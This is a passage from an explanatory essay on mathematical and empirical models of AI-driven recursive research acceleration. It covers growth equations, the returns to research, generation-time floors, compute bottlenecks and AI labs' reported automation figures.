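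Automation changes the source of labour. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which rises as AI systems need less computation for the same work, and let C be the computing power available for research. If AI systems do all the research, L = CA, because the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers when efficiency doubles. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

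If C is constant, this is the original growth equation with k = δC^λ and p = 1 + λ − β. Progress is faster than exponential if λ is greater than β, because the growing workforce then outweighs the growing difficulty. For example, if each further 10% improvement takes 5% more work than the last, β is about 0.5, and with λ = 1, p is about 1.5. If each takes 15% more work, β is about 1.5 and p is about 0.5.

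Even if p were below 1, progress could still jump at the moment of automation. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research organisation GovAI's summary of a September 2026 working paper by Alan Chan and colleagues, estimates that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on frontier AI. If research labour rose a thousandfold and λ were 0.5, progress would immediately become about 32 times faster. The percentage growth rate would then decline because p was below 1, but AI could advance a long way before growth returned to its old pace.

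The substitution L = CA is a strong simplification because research also requires experiments. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replaces L with a combination of labour and computing power for research. If the two could not substitute for each other at all and computing power stayed fixed, extra AI researchers would eventually add nothing to research output, and the growth exponent would fall back to 1 − β.

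Keeping C constant can also make the feedback look too weak. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that make each other more productive. Higher economic output also pays for more research. In the model, these two loops can offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Two quantities called r

Much of the recent literature describes the same threshold using the returns to research, a ratio r = λ/β. When research effort grows steadily, algorithmic efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of cumulative effort. Under full automation, a doubling of efficiency also doubles the AI workforce. If r is above 1, the larger workforce more than makes up for the problems getting harder, so the next doubling comes sooner.

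Both r = λ/β and p are above 1 exactly when λ is greater than β. They usually differ, however, because p = 1 + β(r − 1). If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, then r is 2 and p is 1.4. Halving both λ and β leaves r at 2 but lowers p to 1.2, which doubles the time to the singularity for the same initial growth rate. The ratio r therefore shows whether growth is faster than exponential, but not how quickly it accelerates.

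Ord uses r for the exponent p, but *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) and *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) use it for λ/β. The second paper discusses estimates of λ/β on both sides of 1. Both quantities have a threshold at 1, so a reader can confuse them without noticing. But if λ/β is 3 and β is 0.2, the growth exponent p is only 1.4. A reader who mistook the 3 for p would predict a singularity in a fifth of the time that p = 1.4 implies.

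### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, all growth that is faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of using a power of A. He replaces kA^p with any function f(A) that stays positive. At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the total time to reach infinity is the sum of all those small times:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from the starting level A₀ to infinity

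The curve has a finite-time singularity exactly when this integral is finite. For kA^p, the integral is finite only when p is above 1.

Ord's main counterexample is dA/dt = A log A, for which the integral is infinite. Its solution is A = A₀^(e^t), where t is in years. Starting from 2, A reaches about 7 after one year, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and 27 million billion after four. A eventually overtakes every exponential curve but remains finite at all times.

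The doublings get shorter, but too slowly to fit infinitely many of them into a finite time. The tenth doubling takes roughly a tenth of a year and the hundredth roughly a hundredth of a year. The sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ... grows without limit, even though its terms approach zero.

Each AI researcher could contribute slightly more as the research community grows, because people benefit a little from each other's work. If A is the number of researchers and each one's contribution is proportional to log A, total progress is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil argued for the same form in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec. Ord considers it a narrow possibility among equations of this kind, since even slight duplication of work or depletion of ideas could slow growth.

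### Yudkowsky's sequence

A much simpler argument for a singularity was circulating on the Extropians' mailing list in November 1996. Yudkowsky observed that computing power doubled every two years. If the researchers were computer programs, he argued, it would double every two *subjective* years, as the researchers experience them. After the first doubling they would do two years' work in one calendar year, after the second in six months, and so on. The doublings would take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years, so computing power would reach infinity four years after the programs matched human researchers.

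The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff had published a similar model in 1985. Yudkowsky reused the argument to open *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), the essay that made it widely known.

This is the growth equation with p = 2, because the growth rate doubles every time A doubles. If the researchers benefited from every small improvement immediately instead of after each full doubling, the singularity would arrive after about 2.9 years. In Jones's terms, λ is 1 and β is 0. The value for λ is easy to defend, since a researcher who thinks twice as fast doesn't duplicate a colleague's work. But setting β to 0 assumes that improving chips never gets harder, and the chip industry's falling research productivity shows that it does.

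Hanson (1996) immediately objected on the list that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument for the doublings. The next day Leitl (1996) denied that computing power was still doubling every two years. He thought progress came in jumps and would soon reach the limits of the optical process that prints chips. Leitl was wrong about the timing by decades, but Yudkowsky's sequence does depend on something keeping the doublings going.

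Yudkowsky thought the sequence was, if anything, too pessimistic. In a passage quoted in *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a 1998 thread, he pointed out that it assumes only the researchers' speed improves, when the quality of their thought might improve too. Yudkowsky (2013) gave a more general formulation in *Intelligence explosion microeconomics*, identifying the key issue as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much a system improves by putting its earlier gains back into research. The ratio r is one way to measure these returns.

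Moravec found that the generations can take a finite total time even if the machines' speed doesn't double with each one. The total is finite if the second generation is four times as fast as the first, the third nine times, the fourth sixteen times, and so on, but infinite if they are only two, three and four times as fast.

### Generation time

Generation time is how long one self-improvement loop takes, from an AI system to the successor it helps build. Ord argues that it is neglected but pivotal to how any intelligence explosion would unfold. An equation for dA/dt assumes that every improvement speeds up research immediately, which can be a good approximation when the loop is very short. For example, if a microphone picks up sound from a loudspeaker 30 metres away, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, which people often don't notice. But training an AI model can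 take months, and that delay changes the mathematics.

If every trip takes the same time, there can be no finite-time singularity, however large the improvements are. Suppose A starts at 1 and each trip adds A² to it. A then grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and more than three million. It is still finite after any number of trips, although under the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², it reaches infinity after one unit of time.

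Ord proves that a singularity in such a process requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period, and A to rise without limit over those trips. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on fail the first condition, because their sum has no limit. Times that shrink only slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01 for the nth trip, satisfy it. The improvements per trip could even get smaller, as long as their sum had no limit.

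Doubling time is a poor substitute for generation time here. A loop could always take a month but multiply A by 2 on the first trip, by 4 on the second and by 16 on the third. Its doubling time would fall from a month to two weeks and then to one week, and would approach zero if the pattern continued. But the process would never reach a singularity, because only twelve trips fit into a year.

Ord therefore considers curves that outpace every exponential without reaching infinity to be the normal result of a strongly accelerating self-improvement loop, rather than a narrow exception.

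### A floor of three months

Suppose that no doubling in Yudkowsky's sequence can take less than three months. The first four doublings take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, which brings A to 16 after three years and nine months. Every later doubling also takes three months, so A grows 16-fold a year. Four years from the start, A is 32, whereas without the minimum it would be infinite.

The growth rate depends heavily on both the length of the floor and the gain per trip. With a floor of six months, A would eventually grow fourfold a year, and with a floor of one month, about 4,000-fold. If each three-month trip improved A by only 10%, A would grow 46% a year.

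The floor depends on which part of AI development the loop improves. In Ord's examples, an AI system can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions, in seconds. Better pretraining, the long first stage of training a model, takes months to develop. A successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips might take decades. The fastest loops affect only a small part of AI development, so their gains would probably run out unless the slower parts improved too.

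Training time is the most obvious obstacle for software. Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, a summary of the same working paper by Chan and colleagues, lists it among the possible constraints. It adds that hardware improvements enter the loop more slowly because companies must manufacture chips and build data centres. More efficient algorithms could shorten training, although a company might use the savings to train a larger model instead. Ord expects training time to eventually reach a minimum. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

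Even with a floor, growth may not settle at a steady rate. Li and colleagues model a fixed delay between finding an idea and deploying it in the AI systems that do the research. They prove that any such delay removes the singularity, whatever the value of r. But if r is above 1, growth still accelerates. With a three-month delay and an r of about 1.39, based on central estimates by Chan and colleagues, they find that the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. If A had grown a thousandfold, its total growth would reach a millionfold about six months later and a trillionfold about six months after that.

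The steady 16-fold growth comes from assuming that each generation brings exactly one doubling. In the model by Li and colleagues, the workforce grows with every generation, so each generation achieves more than the last. Ord finds a constant percentage gain per generation quite plausible, but this would require something other than labour to limit the gain, such as a fixed number of experiments per generation. Without such a limit, a three-month minimum per generation would prevent growth from becoming infinite in a finite time, but would rule out little else.

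### When chance decides the date

The growth equation gives an exact date for the singularity, but this precision is misleading even if the equation's assumptions are right. Li and colleagues replaced smooth progress with separate ideas that arrive at random and each multiply A by the same factor. A larger A makes further ideas arrive sooner. They assumed an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months and a growth exponent of 1.39. With these values and no randomness or delay, the singularity comes after about 17 months.

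| Improvement from each idea | Average time to singularity | Range that covers 90% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months |

Li and colleagues stress that these numbers illustrate the model and do not forecast AI development. But the numbers show that take-off is much harder to date if it depends on a few large breakthroughs. So Yudkowsky and Hanson's old disagreement over whether progress comes from a few deep insights or many small ones also matters for timing.

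The size of each improvement also affects how much warning people would get. Li and colleagues imagined an ideal observer who sees every idea, knows the initial rate, and wants to distinguish accelerating from steady progress with an error rate of 5%. If each idea brings a 1% improvement, the observer needs 130 ideas, which take about seven months on average to arrive and leave about ten months before the singularity. If each idea doubles A, the observer needs only nine, but they take more than 17 months to arrive and leave fewer than two. Real observers would do worse, because they see published models and benchmark scores instead of individual ideas.

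Clear evidence that progress is accelerating would not establish that it leads to a singularity. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, the curve would still be finite on every date. Ord points out that the condition for a singularity concerns the whole future course of A, but researchers can measure returns only over the range that AI has already covered. He would count a measured p above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion, because returns could fall later.

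### Ceilings and likelihood

Besides a minimum generation time, there may be a ceiling on A itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict everything in a chaotic system. Silicon chips, neural networks, gaps in the training data or a flaw in the system that began the process could impose lower ceilings. Ord therefore warns against assuming that an intelligence explosion must end in near-omniscience.

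He considers the following course plausible. AI progress is exponential while people do the research. As AI takes over, generation times fall from human to machine speed, and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once generation times can get no shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but much steeper. Finally, A approaches its ceiling and levels off. If each generation always brought the same percentage gain, cutting the generation time from one year to three months would raise the growth rate fourfold and no further. The accelerating phase could then be quite short.

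Ord gives no numerical probabilities. He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can approach zero, so he regards growth towards a singularity as harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. He does not find this very reassuring. If automation made AI research ten times faster and had no other effect, the shape of the curve would not change, but society would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

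### What infinity and efficiency mean

None of these models is a prediction that AI will become infinitely capable. Ord doubts that anyone working in the field believes this, and Li and colleagues report that Chan and colleagues interpret infinite progress as the point where their model breaks down. A curve with a singularity can still be useful before it reaches the singularity. The 1960 model of world population, for example, fitted about two thousand years of data even though it ended in an infinite population. If AI progress followed such a curve through several orders of magnitude and then levelled off, the equation would still have described the most important part of the growth correctly.

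In the models based on Jones's equation, A is algorithmic efficiency, so when A doubles, the same computers do twice as much of the same kind of work. These models do not describe growing intelligence either. Ord calls what they describe a labour explosion. He treats it as something of a lower bound, since automated researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But it is a lower bound only if the first automated researchers can do the whole job. If they cannot judge which questions are worth asking, running more copies might not make up for that weakness.

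Some measures of AI could reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a system completed every task of the kind in the test, whatever its length. Measured by success rate, the same system would score 100%. Ord notes that such a system might still be poor at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or doing creative work.

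## How strong the feedback loop is now

If AI systems did all AI research, progress would speed itself up as long as r, the returns to research, stayed above 1. Today they do only part of it, so the strength of the loop also depends on how much each improvement in AI adds to research. Economists have roughly estimated both. Most central estimates of r are above 1, but the best available estimate for today's partial automation is below the threshold for self-accelerating progress.

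### Estimating the returns to research

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles every six months and effort doubles every year, efficiency doubles twice for each doubling of effort, so r is 2.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, makes comparisons of this kind for several industries and is the source of the eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity that Thorstad cites. Even with that fall, r for chips was about 5, because the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled only about four times. Research productivity falls in any field that needs more and more effort to keep growing at the same rate, but take-off depends on whether the technology improves faster than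 effort grows. Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, however, which covers equipment as well as people. GovAI notes that r is lower when only the labour increases.

The evidence on software is thinner. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho surveyed it in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) and found that returns may be high enough for a singularity, though results were mixed across fields.

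In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated that the efficiency of AI software doubles about every six months. They chose a figure between two existing estimates. The first was that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. This leaves out improvements made after the main training run. The second was that the cost of running a model of a given quality halved about every 3.6 months, but this includes the effects of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.

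Eth and Davidson then compared this with growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1, though not by a large margin. Staff numbers at the leading AI companies have recently grown two- to threefold a year, doubling every 8 to 12 months. If efficiency doubled every six months, r would be between about 1.3 and 2, but if it doubled only every 14 months, r would be below 0.9.

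Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research, and GovAI relies mainly on their results. The central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2. Only the last interval excludes a slowdown in research after full automation.

These estimates of r could be too high or too low. Some gains that researchers credit to better algorithms may have depended on the computing power AI companies were rapidly adding throughout the period, which would make the estimates too high. Most estimates also ignore improvements made after the main training run, which would make them too low. Ho and Whitfill estimated the number of researchers by counting authors on published papers, which could bias the result either way. In addition, r in these studies concerns the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI systems a company can run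 as researchers depends on the efficiency of running them, and nobody knows whether the two have similar returns.

### How big an explosion would be

Full automation would begin with a jump in the number of researchers. GovAI estimates the size of that jump from tokens, the short pieces of text that language models read and write. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would equal the daily work of 20 million researchers, though GovAI allows that the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low.

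The calculation assumes that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems. Forethought warns that the first such systems might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of expert thought. At a thousand times the cost, OpenAI's 20 million researchers would become 20,000. That would still be more than any AI company employs to do research, but the jump would be far smaller. Eth and Davidson roughly estimate that the extra researchers would make efficiency double every one or two months instead of every six.

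After the jump, r determines whether progress speeds up further. GovAI averages Ho and Whitfill's results, giving λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the pace of progress rises tenfold in about 17 months, so that a year's worth of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. Less than two months later, the modeled pace becomes infinite. Most of the predicted acceleration comes just before the model breaks down, so "tenfold" is best treated as an illustration.

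Davidson and Thomas Houlden dealt with this by adding a ceiling on software progress. In *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), they ran many simulations, varying the initial jump, the distance to the ceiling and the returns to research (r), which ranged from 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. They concluded that full automation had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one.

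The distance to the ceiling is the weakest part of that estimate. Davidson and Houlden got it by asking various people how far software could improve on the efficiency of the human brain. In the comments, one of the two accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in the simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

### The loop at today's level of automation

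People still do much of the work of AI research, so r alone cannot show whether progress is already speeding itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, worked out a condition that applies at any level of automation. Their loop has three links:

- Better algorithms make AI systems more capable.
- More capable systems add to the research effort.
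- More research effort produces better algorithms.

Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The third also has to allow for ideas getting harder to find, and once it does, it is the return to research. Progress accelerates by itself if the three numbers multiply to more than 1:

(algorithms → capability) × (capability → research effort) × (return to research) > 1

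Economists call this self-sustaining acceleration because it needs no growth in human researchers or computing power. If the product is below 1, AI still helps, but companies must keep adding people and chips to maintain the pace. Under full automation, doubling the efficiency of AI systems doubles the number of AI researchers, so the first two numbers multiply to 1 and the condition becomes r > 1.

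Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (mainly staff and computing power for experiments) both triple every year.

They use the Epoch Capabilities Index to link algorithms to capability. Their elasticity is 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. This fits the record fairly well. Tripling efficiency each year would add about 7 points, and the four- or fivefold annual growth in training computing power would add another 9 or 10, for a total slightly above the 15 points a year that Epoch has measured.

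Nobody has measured the remaining link, from capability to research effort, so Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong it would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. The threshold is 1 divided by 6.5, or 0.154, which means each additional point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the company would reach the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

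They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to 9% per point. An average of 15% per point would have required productivity to rise more than ninefold.

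At 9% per point, the feedback loop has a bit more than half the strength it needs. A doubling of algorithmic efficiency increases research effort by about 48%, but the increase would have to be 100% to keep the next doubling from taking longer.

#### What could move the two numbers

Published estimates of the inputs vary enough to close the gap between 9% and 15% or make it much wider. Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

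| Assumption | Needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' central case | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, not threefold | 7% | 9% |
| The return to research is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's highest central estimate | 8% | 9% |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year, not threefold | 23% | 9% |
| AI makes staff 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not four times | 15% | 2% to 4% |
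| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, a third of research costs | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last eight of the 16 points | 15% | 19% |

The tenfold figure for algorithmic efficiency is a 2026 estimate by Ho that covers every stage of AI development, while the threefold figure covers only the main training run. Ho and Whitfill's 1.9 is an imperfect substitute for the return to research in this calculation, because they counted researchers but not computing power. The higher growth of inputs is plausible for 2026, because OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

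The estimate of the actual gain is more likely to be too high than too low. It relies on engineers' judgments of their own productivity, and Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. A May 2026 METR survey of technical workers, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Labour is also only one input to AI research, so making people four times as productive does not quadruple the research. The figures are also slightly mismatched, because the fourfold gain comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16-point lead belongs to a different model.

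The last row of the table is the best reason not to be reassured by the 9% figure, which is an average over about a year and a half. Early models probably contributed much less per point than recent ones, so Cunningham and colleagues expect the figure to be rising and do not rule out that it will soon cross the threshold. GovAI likewise concludes that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

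The calculation also leaves out the economic loop, in which income from AI pays for more chips and data. Companies are already growing this way, so AI progress could accelerate even if the loop through algorithms stayed too weak to sustain itself. But this acceleration would be slower and would depend on investors, power stations and chip factories.

### Whether researchers can replace experiments

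If an AI company suddenly had millions of automated researchers, it would still have the same number of chips for their experiments. Whether this matters depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments by choosing and designing them better. If it is below 1, experiments eventually limit progress no matter how many researchers there are.

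Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period. If the two are good substitutes, companies should have bought much more computing power per employee. They did, and the resulting estimate of σ was 2.58.

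Their other model led to the opposite conclusion. It counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. Those models grew so fast that the cost of each such experiment rose faster than researchers' pay. In this model σ is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without adding large experiments would achieve nothing.

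Each result rests on only 27 observations, and the data for computing power are especially poor. Whitfill and Wu had one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and the second model depends on that number. Epoch AI has since estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. The first model has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of the largest models to the calculation should have changed σ only slightly, and it changed σ enormously. The study is best read as showing that the estimate of σ depends heavily on whether experiments have to grow along with the models.

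Forethought points out that better algorithms have reduced the computing power an experiment needs, so a fixed number of chips could run more and more experiments. Whitfill and Wu object that better algorithms also make the largest models more powerful in the same proportion, so a company can run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. GovAI replies that researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, and that more research might improve these predictions. But ideas that work at small scale often fail at large scale, and for many ideas nobody can tell in advance whether they will.

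Even if experiments limit progress, research could speed up considerably before it reaches that limit. Suppose labour and experiments each account for half of research spending. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, an unlimited supply of labour would at most double the research effort if σ is 0.5, but could raise it sixteenfold if σ is 0.8. Both values rule out an unlimited explosion because they are below 1, but with the second, years of progress could still happen in months.

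#### Efficiency that depends on scale

A loop that runs on software alone also has to keep finding better algorithms while computing power stays fixed. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues report that efficiency in the main stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale, but only 1.5-fold at small scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, brought large gains when trained with a lot of computing power but fairly small gains with less.

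Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with a simple formula in which capability is the smaller of T × A and T × T, where T is training computing power and A is the quality of the algorithms. If T is 100, improving A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but improving A from 100 to 1,000 adds nothing unless T also rises. If reality were anything like this, automated researchers could discover brilliant algorithms that were useless until the company had more chips. In a milder case, where efficiency kept improving at the small-scale rate of 1.5-fold a year, the threshold in the central calculation would rise from 15% to 42% per point.

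The past may be misleading here, because AI companies were building ever larger models and had good reason to look for methods that worked well at large scale. If computing power stopped growing, they would look for methods that made better use of what they had, as university laboratories already do. Gundlach and colleagues' finding is good evidence that estimates of r from the past are too high for a world with fixed computing power, but it can't show how much progress researchers would make within that limit.

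Data could be another bottleneck. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, and that the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, companies get around this with reinforcement learning. This could partly work for AI research too, because a program can test whether a change makes training faster, though it can't so easily test whether a research question was worth asking.

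### The work that AI cannot do

Tasks that only people can do are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and AI speeds up 90 days of the work 100-fold. Those 90 days shrink to 0.9 but the other 10 remain, so the project takes 10.9 days, which is only 9.2 times as fast.

Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the project's speedup to only 9.9 times. If AI instead did 95 days' worth of the work at 100 times human speed, the project would take just under six days and be about 17 times as fast.

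*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of technology on research. Greater efficiency produces more AI research from the same computing power, and greater capability shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Most estimates of r treat better AI as equivalent to more AI, but more AI is less valuable than better AI when the remaining human tasks are the bottleneck. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, so it can only show when AI labour could replace human labour.

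Uneven automation can also produce a growth spurt that fades. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system that depends on two algorithms, only one of which AI can improve. If each accounts for half the computation, even perfecting that one would only double the system's efficiency. Some algorithms are also close to a natural limit. If a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, research can at most double that. Companies could see an impressive acceleration in such areas and mistake it for a lasting one.

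GovAI is more optimistic about hard tasks, because research by Davidson and others suggests that automation can still trigger an explosion if it spreads to new tasks fast enough. But this result is theoretical, and GovAI acknowledges that there are no data on which tasks will remain hard or how much they would slow progress.

### What the laboratories report

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. All the figures below come from the companies or their staff.

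| Company | Measure | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of approved code that AI writes | From low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Code each engineer adds per day | About eight times as much in spring 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic | Share of AI research and development work that Claude leads | From about 1% early in 2026 to 26% in August |
| Anthropic | How often Claude's choice of the next research step beats a person's | From 50% with 2025 models to 64% in April 2026 |
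| OpenAI | Share of research computing power used for AI coding | Up a hundredfold in the six months to July 2026 |

The first two rows are the least informative. AI can write 80% of the code without doing 80% of the work, since people may still decide what the code should do, check it and fix it. Lines of code are also a poor measure of output, and AI models tend to write a lot of them.

The third row is a more ambitious measure, Anthropic's R&D Automation Index. Claude "leads" a piece of work if it completes it with only high-level human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, which is a weakness, but the rise is steep enough to be hard to explain by generous ratings alone. Even if the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else went on as before, research would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

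This helps explain why Anthropic reported such rapid automation but found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but that would not show that the feedback loop was responsible, because Anthropic was also spending much more on computing power.

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. "Intern" is a fair description, since people had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). OpenAI also found that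 GPT-6 Astra failed some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff had solved in hours or days.

Naam argued in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026) that performance on OpenAI's real research tasks had stopped climbing. OpenAI's success rates rose between March and October, which is evidence against a complete standstill but compatible with his more modest point that progress since June has been slower than forecasters expected. Under a self-sustaining acceleration, success rates on such tasks should eventually rise faster and faster, and so far they have not.

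### Tests outside the laboratories

People are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a 2025 experiment, METR had experienced programmers do some tasks with AI tools and some without. The programmers thought the tools had made them about 20% faster, but they actually took 19% longer. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, so the slowdown is probably no longer a good guide to their value. But the programmers' misjudgment is still a good reason to discount the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported and the gain of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's survey.

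In other tests, AI systems attempt the research themselves. An automated system has written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading AI conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than at the main conference. Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished research papers and asked the original authors to judge the results. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, but they suggest that agents can now build and run experiments more reliably than they can produce research that experts would accept.

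METR measured the value of extra AI effort more directly in July 2026, using a public contest to train a small language model called NanoGPT as quickly as possible. Contributors estimated that human labour cost about $2,500 per 1% gain in speed. AI agents found their first improvements for much less, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per attempt, while people kept finding improvements. Cunningham and colleagues compare the agents to apple pickers who quickly take the fruit within reach and then gain little from searching longer.

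If this result holds for AI research in general, spending more on the agents of mid-2026 would have added little to what they could discover. GovAI's millions of automated researchers would then all be making the same easy discoveries. A more capable model could make harder ones, so for now the strength of the loop probably depends much more on how good each new model is than on how many copies a company can run.

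## From faster AI progress to faster change in the economy

Even a self-sustaining feedback loop in AI research would at first change little outside the companies running it. For the change to spread through the economy, AI systems would also have to be good at much more than AI research, and the economy would have to be able to use them quickly.

### Narrow and broad capabilities

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only the narrow ones feed back into AI research. This feedback loop could therefore keep speeding up without AI getting any better at other economically useful work, such as running a hospital.

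Whether broad capabilities would accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on how quickly that gain shrinks. Suppose that every 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency makes further improvements arrive 1.3% faster. The growth exponent is then 1.3, and AI research accelerates. If the benefit to broad capabilities shrinks by 0.2% for each 1% rise in efficiency, the net exponent is 1.1, and broad capabilities accelerate as well. If the benefit shrinks by 0.5%, the net exponent is 0.8, which is below 1, so growth in broad capabilities slows even as algorithmic progress accelerates.

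The benefit could shrink because many kinds of work are much harder to check than a change to AI training. It may take years to learn whether a teaching method or a company reorganisation worked. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow capabilities are likely to accelerate first. They admit the division is too neat, because better algorithms would also help with mathematics, other programming and computational chemistry. A narrow system might also discover how to learn from very few examples, which would be useful in almost any job.

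An acceleration limited to a narrow area could still do great damage. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that someone could use an AI that was superhuman only at software engineering to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

### The argument from history

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* notes that Kurzweil wrote at length about accelerating technology but was reluctant to forecast economic growth from it. Economists who study the question usually call growth explosive when world output rises by about 30% a year or more.

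| Annual growth | Output doubles in | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times as large |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 6.2 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 13.8 times |

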